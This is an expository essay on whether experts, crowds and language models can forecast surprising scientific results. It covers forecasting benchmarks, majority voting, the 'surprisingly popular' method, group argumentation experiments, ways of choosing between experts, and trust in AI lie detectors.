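DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 experts, mostly economists and psychologists, to predict the sizes of several new effects, which is harder than predicting whether a known effect will replicate. The researchers paid 9,861 online workers $1 each to press the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes. They divided the workers among 18 treatments, which differed in about one paragraph of instructions. Some treatments offered a bonus for every 100 points, while others told workers how well people had done before or gave money to charity. The experts saw the results of three treatments and predicted the other 15.

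The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Experts with a higher academic rank, more citations or research on the relevant topic were no more accurate than the others. Students and online workers were worse at predicting how many points people would score, but they ranked the treatments as well as the experts did. The online workers' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the experts.

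The experts' largest mistake was about very low pay. Some psychologists have argued that a tiny payment can reduce effort because it replaces people's own motivation. In *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017), the experts on average expected a 12% loss of effort from this cause when workers earned a tenth of a cent per 100 points. There was no such loss, and these workers scored 24% more than those who earned no bonus. Forecasts based on published studies of similar treatments were also much too low. The online setting may have been unusual, or the studies behind the idea may have been misleading.

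Averaging could not correct this mistake, because it removes only the errors that forecasters do not share. If their individual errors are independent, then for any one result

expected squared error of the average = (shared error)² + (variance of individual errors) / n

where n is the number of forecasters. With 208 forecasters, the last term almost disappears, but the shared error is as large as it was for one person. A result that surprises nearly everyone in a field is one on which they share an error. The average of many experts can therefore be an excellent guide to ordinary results and still be badly wrong about an implausible truth.

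*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger sample of 53,298 forecasts of 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was informative but overestimated effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field made no difference. More confident forecasters were, if anything, less accurate.

### Neuroscience abstracts and laboratory experiments

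Language models clearly outperformed neuroscientists on BrainBench, an early comparison of models with experts. For this 2024 test, Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues took recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and created a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. The neuroscientists and the models had to choose the real one. The 171 neuroscientists were right about 63% of the time, and the language models averaged about 81%. Guessing would have given 50%.

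The models did not explain their choices or even state them. The researchers instead calculated the perplexity of each version, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ)]

Here N is the number of words or word fragments, and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave the i-th one after seeing those before it. If the model gave every word a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's answer.

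This method selects the result with the lower perplexity, meaning the one the model found more predictable, so it fails when the altered result is the more predictable one. Perplexity seems to reflect what scientists mean by surprise, since *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) reports higher perplexity for papers that scientists call surprising. A model could therefore score 81% and still fail on many of the most surprising results, if these were a small share of the test.

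Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, reported much lower scores for both experts and models. They drew 405 questions from experiments in physics, chemistry and biology and gave forecasters a description of the set-up and measurements. Depending on the question, forecasters chose from listed answers, gave a number or described the outcome. The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts answering questions in their own specialities scored about 20%.

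The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5, and their accuracy rose from about 5% at the lowest rating to about 80% at the highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. A researcher could therefore use the experts' ratings, but not the models', to decide which experiments to skip. The models were more accurate on questions that the experts had rated as more predictable, so experts could choose which questions to give them.

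If the experts scored 80% on questions in their best category and at least 5% on the rest, their average of 20% means that the best category contained at most a fifth of their answers. A low feasibility rating also isn't a sign that the true result was implausible. An expert might have no idea how fast an unfamiliar reaction would go and find any of a dozen answers believable.

### Why the tests disagree

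The form of the question explains much of the difference between the two tests. BrainBench participants only had to recognise the true result in a complete abstract, whereas people who design experiments have no finished abstract to compare. A complete abstract may contain clues, such as why the researchers chose a particular method, and Luo and colleagues found that the models did considerably worse without the surrounding text.

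Answer choices also affect scores within SciPredict. Nearly all the models did worse on the same experiments when Sehwag and colleagues removed the choices from the multiple-choice questions and asked for the answer in words. Multiple-choice questions made up 40% of the total and had three or four options each. If each had one right answer, someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13% overall. The worst model scored barely above that.

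Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found an even larger effect of question format, using questions based on 4,760 scientific advances. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the correct method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. When asked whether a stated advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Multiple-choice questions include the correct method among the options, which reveals that the problem has a solution. With a yes-or-no question, the model has to decide whether to believe the claim.

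A model can also score well because it has already read the answer. Researchers try to prevent this by using results that appeared after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text is meant to end. Scientists often post drafts before publication, so models may still have read some of the results in BrainBench, although Luo and colleagues looked for signs of memorised abstracts and found none. SciPredict used papers published after March 2025 and turned off web search. GPT-5.2 could still have read some of those papers in training, since OpenAI gives it a cutoff of August 2025. But this would have raised the models' scores, so it cannot explain why they were so low.

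Wu and colleagues compared advances from before and after a model's cutoff. GPT-5.4's multiple-choice score was about 83% on earlier advances and 79% on later ones, which suggests that memory contributed little. Its yes-or-no score was about 50% even on earlier advances, whose answers might have been in its training text, so its low score on later advances is weak evidence that predicting future results is especially difficult for it. The model may not have retained the papers' findings, or the questions may have been too hard to tell apart from their altered versions. Testing models trained only on old text would guard better against contamination.

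Accuracy also depends on the subject, and AI does better at forecasting social science. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate the answers of Americans in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and they stayed accurate for studies that were not yet public at the model's training cutoff. Like the human forecasters, GPT-4 overestimated effect sizes. A model's predictions can also correlate well with results overall but be wrong on particular questions. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments* (2026) finds that errors varied widely between interventions, and that models sometimes predicted an effect in the wrong direction.

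Newer models have done well at forecasting results in economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' cutoffs. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Unlike in SciPredict, the models' stated uncertainty was also a useful guide to their accuracy. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 75% to 83% of the time. Wider ranges went with larger errors. Vivalt tested newer models in a different subject and asked for numerical ranges rather than ratings from 1 to 5, so it is hard to say which of these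 changes explains the difference from SciPredict. She did not test human forecasters on the same studies.

Models may predict the results of AI research better than experts do, but the evidence is limited. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a system built for the task chose the better of two research ideas in 64.4% of 45 pairs, while the majority vote of experts was right in 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs.

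### Missing the surprises

None of this settles whether people or AI systems can recognise implausible truths. Recent studies divide accuracy by field, question format or model, but seldom by how far a result contradicted expectations. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that 90 of 100 experiments turn out as most specialists expect and 10 turn out the opposite way:

| Forecaster | Correct on the 90 expected results | Correct on the 10 surprises | Overall accuracy |
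|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the expected result | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Sometimes predicts a surprise | 72 | 8 | 80% |

The forecaster who ranks first on overall accuracy misses every surprise. The one who ranks second predicts 26 surprises, of which 8 (31%) are real. That is about three times the base rate, so these predictions would be valuable to someone looking for experiments worth running.

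Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of opioid drug could strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. The model answered no, because such a new and narrow claim had a low base rate, but researchers did show it that month. A reasonable sceptic would have argued the same way, and would be right about most claims of this kind.

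Even a forecaster who uses the available information as well as possible will underestimate the most surprising results. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict the effects of 288 proposed changes on the scores of machine-learning programs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the effect correctly for 82% of the changes that could be analysed. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large effects. For Opus 5.5, the line relating predicted to actual effects had a slope of 0.61, so an actual improvement of 2 units went with a predicted improvement of about 1.2.

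Bansal and colleagues treat this underestimation as a bias, but some of it is unavoidable. If a forecaster can't tell which of several promising ideas will produce a very large gain, she should predict a moderate gain for each, and her prediction will then be too low for the one that does. If a forecaster's predictions are right on average at every level, the slope of the line relating predicted to actual gains equals R². Opus 5.5 had a slope of 0.61 and an R² of 0.49, so its predictions were, if anything, too extreme. The ratio of R² to the slope implies that when it predicted a gain of 1 unit, the actual gain averaged about 0.8. Even more extreme predictions would be closer to the large surprises but less accurate overall.

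In Vivalt's results, a few papers account for much of the models' error, so an average isn't enough. Those papers may contain the real surprises, or their estimates may just be noisy. Human forecasts of the same studies would help to tell which, because noisy results need not contradict people's expectations in any consistent way.

A fair test would measure surprise using people other than the forecasters being scored. If researchers selected results that a group of experts had got wrong, those experts would automatically score zero, which is worse than random guessing. Instead, one group should state its expectations in advance, and a second group, or an AI system, should make the forecasts. Researchers could then report how many surprising results each forecaster correctly predicted and how often it predicted a surprise that did not happen. The Social Science Prediction Platform could support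 such a test because its purpose includes comparing results with scientists' earlier beliefs, according to BITSS's *Forecasting Social Science Results*.

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) counted hypotheses about machine learning that were true although a panel of language models had given them less than a 50% chance. At first, the study asked the panel only how likely an effect was to be higher under a certain condition, and subtracted the answer from 100% to get the chance that it would be lower. This ignored the possibility of no difference, so it could overstate the chance the panel gave to a lower result. Suppose the panel gave 10% to higher, 10% to lower and 80% to no difference. If the effect proved to be lower, the calculation would record that the panel had given this result a 90% chance, when it had given it 10%.

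## Groups in which the majority is wrong

Voting, like averaging forecasts, cannot remove an error that most people share, so a group needs another method to find a correct answer that most of its members reject.

### Why more voters can make things worse

Suppose 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 40% chance of being right. The majority is right only if at least 51 of them are. On average about 40 will be right, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is right only about 2% of the time. The majority of a committee of 11 such people would be right about 25% of the time, and a single voter 40% of the time.

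In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how the accuracy of a majority vote depends on the accuracy of each voter. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 101 is right 98% of the time, which is why majorities often do well. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review, reports that the majority verdict of independent dermatologists can be more accurate than the best single dermatologist at diagnosing skin cancer. But adding members to a panel, such as one that votes after a debate between AI systems, helps only if the members are right more than half the time. They probably aren't right that often about a true claim that most of them find implausible.

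Voters can reason well and still be right less than half the time. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked 20 art professionals to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. Most works sell for less than $30,000, so a professional who sees an unfamiliar one is sensible to guess low. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The majority did worse because each professional had allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so the vote counted that fact 20 times.

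One remedy is to give confident voters more weight. According to *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, this is the statistically optimal way to combine votes under fairly general conditions, and real groups weigh their members' opinions in much the same way. With this weighting, a correct minority can outvote the majority only if it is considerably more confident.

### The surprisingly popular answer

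Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed asking each person for their own answer and for the percentage of other people they expect to give each answer. The organiser averages the predictions and chooses the answer that was more common than predicted. They call this the "surprisingly popular" answer.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. In one of their studies, people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while people who said no expected to be in the minority.

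Prelec and colleagues illustrate the method with a numerical example. Suppose that everyone knows Philadelphia is a big city and, from that alone, puts the odds that it is the capital at 7 to 5. Everyone also knows that 95% of people would say yes if it were the capital and 67% would say yes if it were not, but they don't know which is the case.

1. People consult their memories. For someone whose memory suggests yes, the likelihood ratio is 95 to 67, or about 10 to 7, which turns odds of 7 to 5 into 2 to 1. She votes yes and is 67% confident. For someone whose memory suggests no, the ratio is 1 to 7, which leaves odds of 1 to 5. He votes no and is 83% confident.
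2. People predict the vote by averaging 95% and 67%, weighted by how likely they think each situation is. The yes voter predicts that 86% will say yes, and the no voter predicts 71%.
3. The organiser compares the predictions with the votes. Two thirds of the voters said yes, so the average prediction is 81%, but the actual figure is 67%. "No" received 33% of the votes when people had expected 19%, so it wins.

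Nobody could have found this answer from the votes and confidence ratings alone. Prelec and colleagues show why by comparing Philadelphia with Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Initial odds that it is the capital | 7 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Would say yes if it were the capital | 95% | 67% |
| Would say yes if it were not | 67% | 17% |
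| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

The votes and confidence ratings are identical for the two cities but the correct answers differ, so any rule that used only the votes and ratings would get one city wrong.

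The method works in this example because every prediction falls between the two possible vote shares, while the actual share is one of the two. It requires people to be more likely to say yes when yes is true than when it is false, which is also the condition Earman set for witnesses to a miracle. This can hold even if most people say yes in both cases.

The mathematical guarantee needs stronger assumptions. It requires a very large number of respondents whose private evidence is independent once the right answer is fixed. They must share the same starting odds, know how people would vote if each answer were the right one, and apply Bayes' rule correctly. The correct answer still wins if people predict the vote only for the case they think more likely. If they have no idea how others will vote and write 50%, the result moves towards the majority's answer. If the respondents' evidence is misleading,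 the method will pick the answer that best fits it, which will be wrong.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the questions for which they also collected confidence ratings, it made 36% fewer errors than majority voting and 24% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though that difference could be due to chance.

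The gains depended heavily on the questions. On state capitals, the method made 48% fewer errors than majority voting. Each question asked whether a state's largest city was its capital. In about two thirds of states it is not, so many of the questions, like the one about Philadelphia, were likely to mislead people. On general knowledge, the method reduced errors by only 14%, although the majority had been wrong on about half the questions in pilot tests. For most of these questions, the average predicted vote share was between 40% and 60%, so the predictions gave the method little information for correcting the majority.

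*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* later tested the method on American football games and found no advantage among ordinary participants. The method picked 51.4% of winners, compared with 53.9% for majority voting and 55.6% for confidence weighting. Among participants whose expertise the researchers had assessed, it did best, at 60.2%, but beat confidence weighting by only one game. The percentages imply about 216 games, so most of these differences may be luck. Football is also a hard case for the method because nobody knows the result of a game that hasn't been played, so there is no informed minority.

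A more serious problem for implausible truths is that very few people may believe them. Suppose 2% of specialists accept a true claim. The claim is surprisingly popular only if specialists predict, on average, that fewer than 2% will accept it. If five in a hundred answer 50% because they have no idea, the average is at least 2.5%, and the method rejects the claim even if all the others predict 0%. The method can also endorse false claims. If 6% of people believe a conspiracy theory and the average prediction is 4%, the method classifies the theory as true. The theorem rules this out only by assuming that people know how common the belief would be if it were false.

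### When one member can explain the answer

The surprisingly popular method does not use people's reasons for their answers. People who discuss a question can use each other's reasons, but their answers are no longer independent. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) notes that people who see one another's predictions make more similar ones, which can make the crowd less accurate. On problems with a provable answer, though, discussion helps a great deal.

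David Moshman and Molly Geil showed this in 1998 with a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. In a common version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

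Of the 32 students who worked alone, 9% solved the puzzle, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six students. If each student had a 9% chance of solving it alone, only about 41% of the groups would have contained someone who could. Some groups therefore probably worked it out together, although only three students solved it alone, so the true rate for individuals could be a good deal higher than 9%. Most people do not expect discussion to help this much. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reports six studies in which even specialists underestimated the benefit.

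Groups might do well simply because the member who is right is also the most confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, set out to separate the two explanations. They used this puzzle in several of their experiments:

Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

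Most people answer that it's impossible to tell, because the puzzle doesn't say whether Linda is married. But if she is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her, so the answer is yes.

Trouche and colleagues gave 166 people who had made the usual mistake on the puzzle a short written argument for the right answer, with nothing to suggest that its author was confident or an expert. Among them, 39% switched to the right answer. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer. People who were very sure of their wrong answer were no less likely to change it than people who were less sure.

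Trouche and colleagues also tested whether people would accept the argument when it was invalid. They changed the last question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which makes "cannot tell" correct and the same argument for "yes" invalid. One of 26 people accepted the argument, compared with 21 of 50 when it was valid. People were therefore responding to the logic and not just to the wording.

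Trouche and colleagues then put Swiss students into groups of three to five. Alone, 22% of the students had solved the puzzle, and after discussion 63% gave the right answer. All 11 groups in which at least one member had solved it adopted the right answer. In five of those groups, one person persuaded a majority who had agreed on the same wrong answer. In four, the most confident member had started with a wrong answer. The researchers excluded a twelfth group, which rejected the right answer because a widower might be neither married nor unmarried. The exclusion was fair, but it makes the groups' record look slightly better than it was.

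### How a counterintuitive answer spreads

Persuading three classmates is easier than persuading a large community, where most people will hear the argument second-hand. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) tested this with 226 first-year students in 12 groups of about 19. The students worked on the Linda puzzle and another puzzle with a tempting wrong answer, first alone and then with their neighbours. In half the groups neighbours could talk, while in the rest they could only look at each other's answers.

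In the groups that talked, the right answer spread quickly from neighbour to neighbour, even when only 2 of 14 or 3 of 24 students had it at first. Seeing the answers without discussion did not speed up learning. In one group that talked, no student had the right answer at first, and the group never found it.

In a second experiment, online participants read an argument for the right answer to the Linda puzzle and then wrote their own. The researchers passed these arguments on to new participants, continuing for eight generations. The arguments did not become less persuasive. Of 26 people who were convinced by an incomplete argument, 18 wrote out the full reasoning. But at each step Claidière and colleagues passed on only complete, correct arguments, so the experiment shows that good arguments can survive retelling, but not that they usually do.

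Further experiments compared arguments with other reasons to change one's mind:

| What people with the usual wrong answer were given | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
| News that 45 of 50 others had chosen the right answer | 0% |
| The experimenters' word that it was right | 39% |
| Arguments for both answers, with 5 of 50 others on the right side | 47% |
| Arguments for both answers, with 45 of 50 others on the right side | 62% |
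| The experimenters' word and an argument | 78% |

The size of the majority had no effect by itself, and its effect when combined with arguments was too small to distinguish from chance. Ignoring majorities protects people from being misled by a wrong one, but it also prevents them from learning from correct majorities.

Claidière and colleagues also modelled a population in which each new generation solves a puzzle alone and then hears arguments from the previous one. They assume that 10% of people find the right argument unaided. If t is the chance that somebody who hears it can then repeat it correctly, and each person hears N arguments, the share p who end up with the right argument settles where

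p = 0.1 + 0.9 × t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

With t at 50%, p is 18% if people hear one argument each and 49% if they hear three. Among the online participants who read a complete argument, t was about 33%, which makes p 14% with one argument and 29% with three. Even an argument that convinces many listeners may fail to prevail unless people hear it repeatedly.

### When the listener cannot check

The model assumes that nobody who has the right argument ever gives it up. For these puzzles that is close to the truth, and it explains why a small minority can win. Suppose that in each round everybody listens to one other person chosen at random. Let a be the chance that someone who is wrong changes her mind after hearing someone who is right, and b the chance of the reverse. If a share p of the group is right, then on average

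change in p per round = (a − b) × p × (1 − p)

The size of the majority affects how fast opinion moves, but the direction depends only on whether arguments for the right answer change minds more often than arguments for the wrong one. In an experiment with three arithmetic puzzles, Trouche and colleagues found that 18 of 40 arguments for the right answer changed a mind, and none of 35 arguments for the wrong one did. At those rates, 45% and near zero, the right answer should spread from even one person. If arguments for the wrong answer changed minds more often, discussion would spread the wrong answer just as reliably.

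In 1986, the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis described what makes an answer demonstrable in this sense. The group must share a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. One argument may still not be enough. Erdős accepted the Monty Hall answer only after a simulation.

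When one of these conditions fails, the correct minority loses its advantage. In 1993 Iris Levin and Sarah Druyan gave schoolchildren a physics problem that depended on the difference between speed along a path and speed of rotation, a distinction the children had probably never learned. They did worse after discussing the problem. Trouche and colleagues suspect that, for children without the concept, the arguments for the wrong answer were better.

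Confidence also mattered more on one problem that should have been easy. Trouche and colleagues gave French ten-year-olds a version of an old puzzle about a trader who buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, although many people say $10. On two other problems, 14 of the 15 groups in which somebody had found the right answer went on to choose it, but on this one only 8 of 13 did. Confidence in an answer predicted whether the group would choose it about as well as the answer's correctness did.

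Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, found that correct minorities can struggle to persuade their group even in formal logic. They asked 24 groups of Argentine students whether the conclusions of syllogisms followed from their premises. Groups judged implausible conclusions better than individuals did, accepting 88% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, compared with 63% for individuals, and only slightly more of the invalid ones (17% compared with 12%). But when only one member had started with the right answer, the group adopted it just 27% of the time. Most of these failures came from a single invalid argument with a believable conclusion. The students also had only two options, so some of those who were alone in being right may have guessed and had no argument to offer.

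In a second study, Massolo and Traversi used syllogisms with the same logical forms, but about abortion. Groups then followed the majority more often than they followed a lone correct member. Massolo and Traversi suggest that students argued for their political views instead of about the logic, but they call this explanation speculative.

Scientific claims like Semmelweis's fail more of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions. His colleagues could follow his reasoning but could not confirm it in conversation, because it depended on death records and on whether something else could explain them. Klein's objection about epidemics could reasonably have persuaded someone who at first believed Semmelweis, so b in the formula was well above zero.

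Listeners who cannot follow technical evidence have to rely on someone else's expertise, and trust in an expert seems to spread less well than an argument. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (Mercier, 2019) reports experiments in which people in the United States and Japan made a perceptual judgement. Most participants adopted an expert's answer after seeing for themselves that the expert was good at the task, but only a minority mentioned this expertise when they tried to convince others. In a second experiment, participants only read a description of the expert's competence, and significantly fewer of them accepted the answer.

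## Advice that looks wrong and is right

Few people can examine the death records, magnetic surveys or proofs behind a surprising claim. They have to decide whether to believe the person making it, often when somebody equally qualified says the opposite. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for a layperson to settle such a dispute alone, because training gives both experts a large advantage over the layperson. The usual alternative is to judge the experts rather than their arguments.

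### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. She can still watch how the experts debate. Goldman counts it as some evidence of greater knowledge if one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered. He is warier of speed and polish, which a coached witness can acquire without knowing the subject. But a novice may not recognise an empty answer either. Klein could reply "natural variation" to any figures Semmelweis produced, and a listener who only tracked which points were answered would have had to accept that as an answer.

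Counting experts seems safer, but Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a large majority can be worth no more than one person. Suppose that X and Y both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is the product of two factors:

(how much likelier X is to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false) × (how much likelier Y is to agree with X if the claim is true than if it is false)

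If Y copies X regardless of the truth, Y's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing, although Y is exactly as reliable as X. The same holds if Y copies X only 40% of the time, provided the rate is the same for true and false claims. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y might have noticed when X was wrong. So if a teacher's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4, the teacher and a hundred disciples who merely repeat it still have a combined ratio of 4. Two independent experts on the other side, with a ratio of 3 each, have a combined ratio of 9 and should outweigh them. This matters for implausible claims because the experts who reject them often rely on the same evidence, as many gastroenterologists did on the 1954 search that found no bacteria in the stomach.

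Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts certify people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. A credential is therefore weak evidence in a dispute about whether one of those fundamentals is wrong.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by companies. The gap doesn't prove that the companies' reports were wrong, because companies may pay to study the drugs they expect to do well. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what a novice should do if all the experts may be biased, or if she can't tell which ones are. Disputes over implausible claims are often like this, because the discoverer hopes to become famous and the critics may have built careers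 on the theory under attack.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of which expert to trust. A novice can check an expert's past answers even if she couldn't judge the questions when they were asked, because a question can be hard now and easy later. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in the street will know. A driver who has no idea what is wrong with her engine can see that it runs after a mechanic has worked on it. Luck is a poor explanation of repeated successes like these, because there were so many possible wrong answers. The main weakness is that a novice can seldom find the record she needs. A juror, for example, can't look up how often an expert witness has been right.

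### Refusing to be persuaded

A novice who has none of this evidence may still meet an argument she cannot answer. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks she should sometimes ignore it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he posted in 2013 and reposted in 2019, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theory of cosmic catastrophes. Alexander found the book obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He then read other unorthodox historians, several of whom were equally convincing. They could not all be right, since each explained Noah's flood by a different event. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

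Alexander justifies this with Bayes' rule. If false arguments in a field convince him as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his belief. Reading rival theories also gave him a rough test of this. At most one of several incompatible theories can be true, so a reader convinced by all of them has learned that false theories can convince him.

Trouche and colleagues found that people accepted the valid version of the argument about Linda about 11 times as often as the invalid version. Whether a person finds an argument convincing is good evidence of whether it is right for short logic puzzles, but almost no evidence for a book on Bronze Age chronology.

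Alexander also says he refuses to admit even the slightest possibility that such an argument is right. His reasoning doesn't support that, because ignoring an uninformative argument leaves the prior probability unchanged rather than reducing it to zero.

Alexander concedes that learning to ignore arguments has a drawback. He thinks only people who never learn to do this can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong, though they are also more likely to become terrorists or believers in quack medicine. Ignoring arguments also protects whatever a person already believes, and Alexander points out that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird.

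### How people use advice

In 2004 the psychologist Ilan Yaniv reported experiments in which people answered questions with a number, saw somebody else's answer, and then gave a final one. The weight they gave to the advice can be calculated as

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Yaniv measured the weight people gave advice by how far they moved their first answer towards it. Someone who first dates an event to 1820, hears 1850 and settles on 1829 has moved three-tenths of the way, so the weight is 0.3. People gave their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, and they gave advice less weight the further it was from their first answer. People who knew more about the subject discounted advice more. Using advice made answers more accurate, but people could have gained more from it than they did.

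People discount advice most when it is far from their own opinion, as advice that looks wrong always is. They are right to do so if the distance shows that the adviser has made a mistake. But if a listener and an adviser date an event a century apart, the gap shows only that at least one of them is badly wrong. If both are usually within ten years of the truth and each guesses wildly one time in ten, the listener is as likely as the adviser to have guessed. To favour her own answer, she needs some other reason to think that she knows more.

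Laypeople do no better than chance at detecting lies, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 373 people each judged ten written statements, half of them deceptive, about events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline. Next to each statement, they saw a verdict presented as an AI lie detector's, on a scale from −50 (very confident that it was a lie) to +50 (very confident that it was true). They then gave their own verdict on the same scale. The researchers had invented both the detector and its verdicts, which were right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for the others, and told participants how accurate the detector was.

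When the detector labelled a statement a lie, participants moved towards "true" by an average of 17 points with the accurate detector and 22 points with the inaccurate one. When it labelled a statement true, they moved towards "lie" by only 3 and 8 points, respectively.

Participants who used the accurate AI lie detector would have done better if they had simply copied its verdicts. Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. The accurate detector alone had an AUC of 0.90, but the participants who used it reached only 0.76. Participants with the inaccurate detector reached 0.57, not significantly better than the detector's own 0.54. People who thought they were better than the AI at the task tended to stray further from its verdicts.

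Participants departed further from the accurate detector's verdicts when it was confident, the opposite of what Loconte and colleagues had expected. Part of this result is arithmetic, because someone who always moved 40% of the way back to the middle would shift a rating of −5 by 2 points and a rating of −45 by 18. But this would affect both kinds of verdict equally, and the size of the departures, regardless of direction, increased with confidence only for accusations.

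The paper's title calls these rejections incorrect, which is fair for the accurate detector as a whole. It is less fair to blame participants for distrusting the detector's confidence, because the researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so a high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one.

Some reluctance to accept accusations was also reasonable. Participants were not told that half of the statements were lies. If a participant assumed that one statement in ten was a lie, as might be true in ordinary life, she should have given an accusation from the 89% detector only a 47% chance of being right. She might also have doubted the advertised accuracy. MSUToday (2025), a news site of Michigan State University, reports a test in which a real AI system correctly judged 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. It was therefore only 1.07 times as likely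 to flag a lie as to flag a true statement (a likelihood ratio of 1.07).

People may be more likely to follow an AI lie detector's verdict if they asked for it. In an experiment by von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), only 31% of the participants who could request the verdict did so, but most of those who did followed it. They may have trusted the AI more from the start. Another group saw the verdict without asking. According to Cosmos' *Lie-detecting AIs could make people accusative*, 40% of that group called a statement false when the AI did, compared with 13% when the AI called it true. The verdict had an effect, but most people still did not make an accusation when the AI did.

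### Strange moves in Go and chess

Board games allow a fairer test of surprising advice, because the result shows who played better. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move conventionally thought to give the opponent too much territory. An English-language commentator said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous autumn, was also puzzled at first but soon called the move beautiful. AlphaGo won the game and went on to win the match by four games to one.

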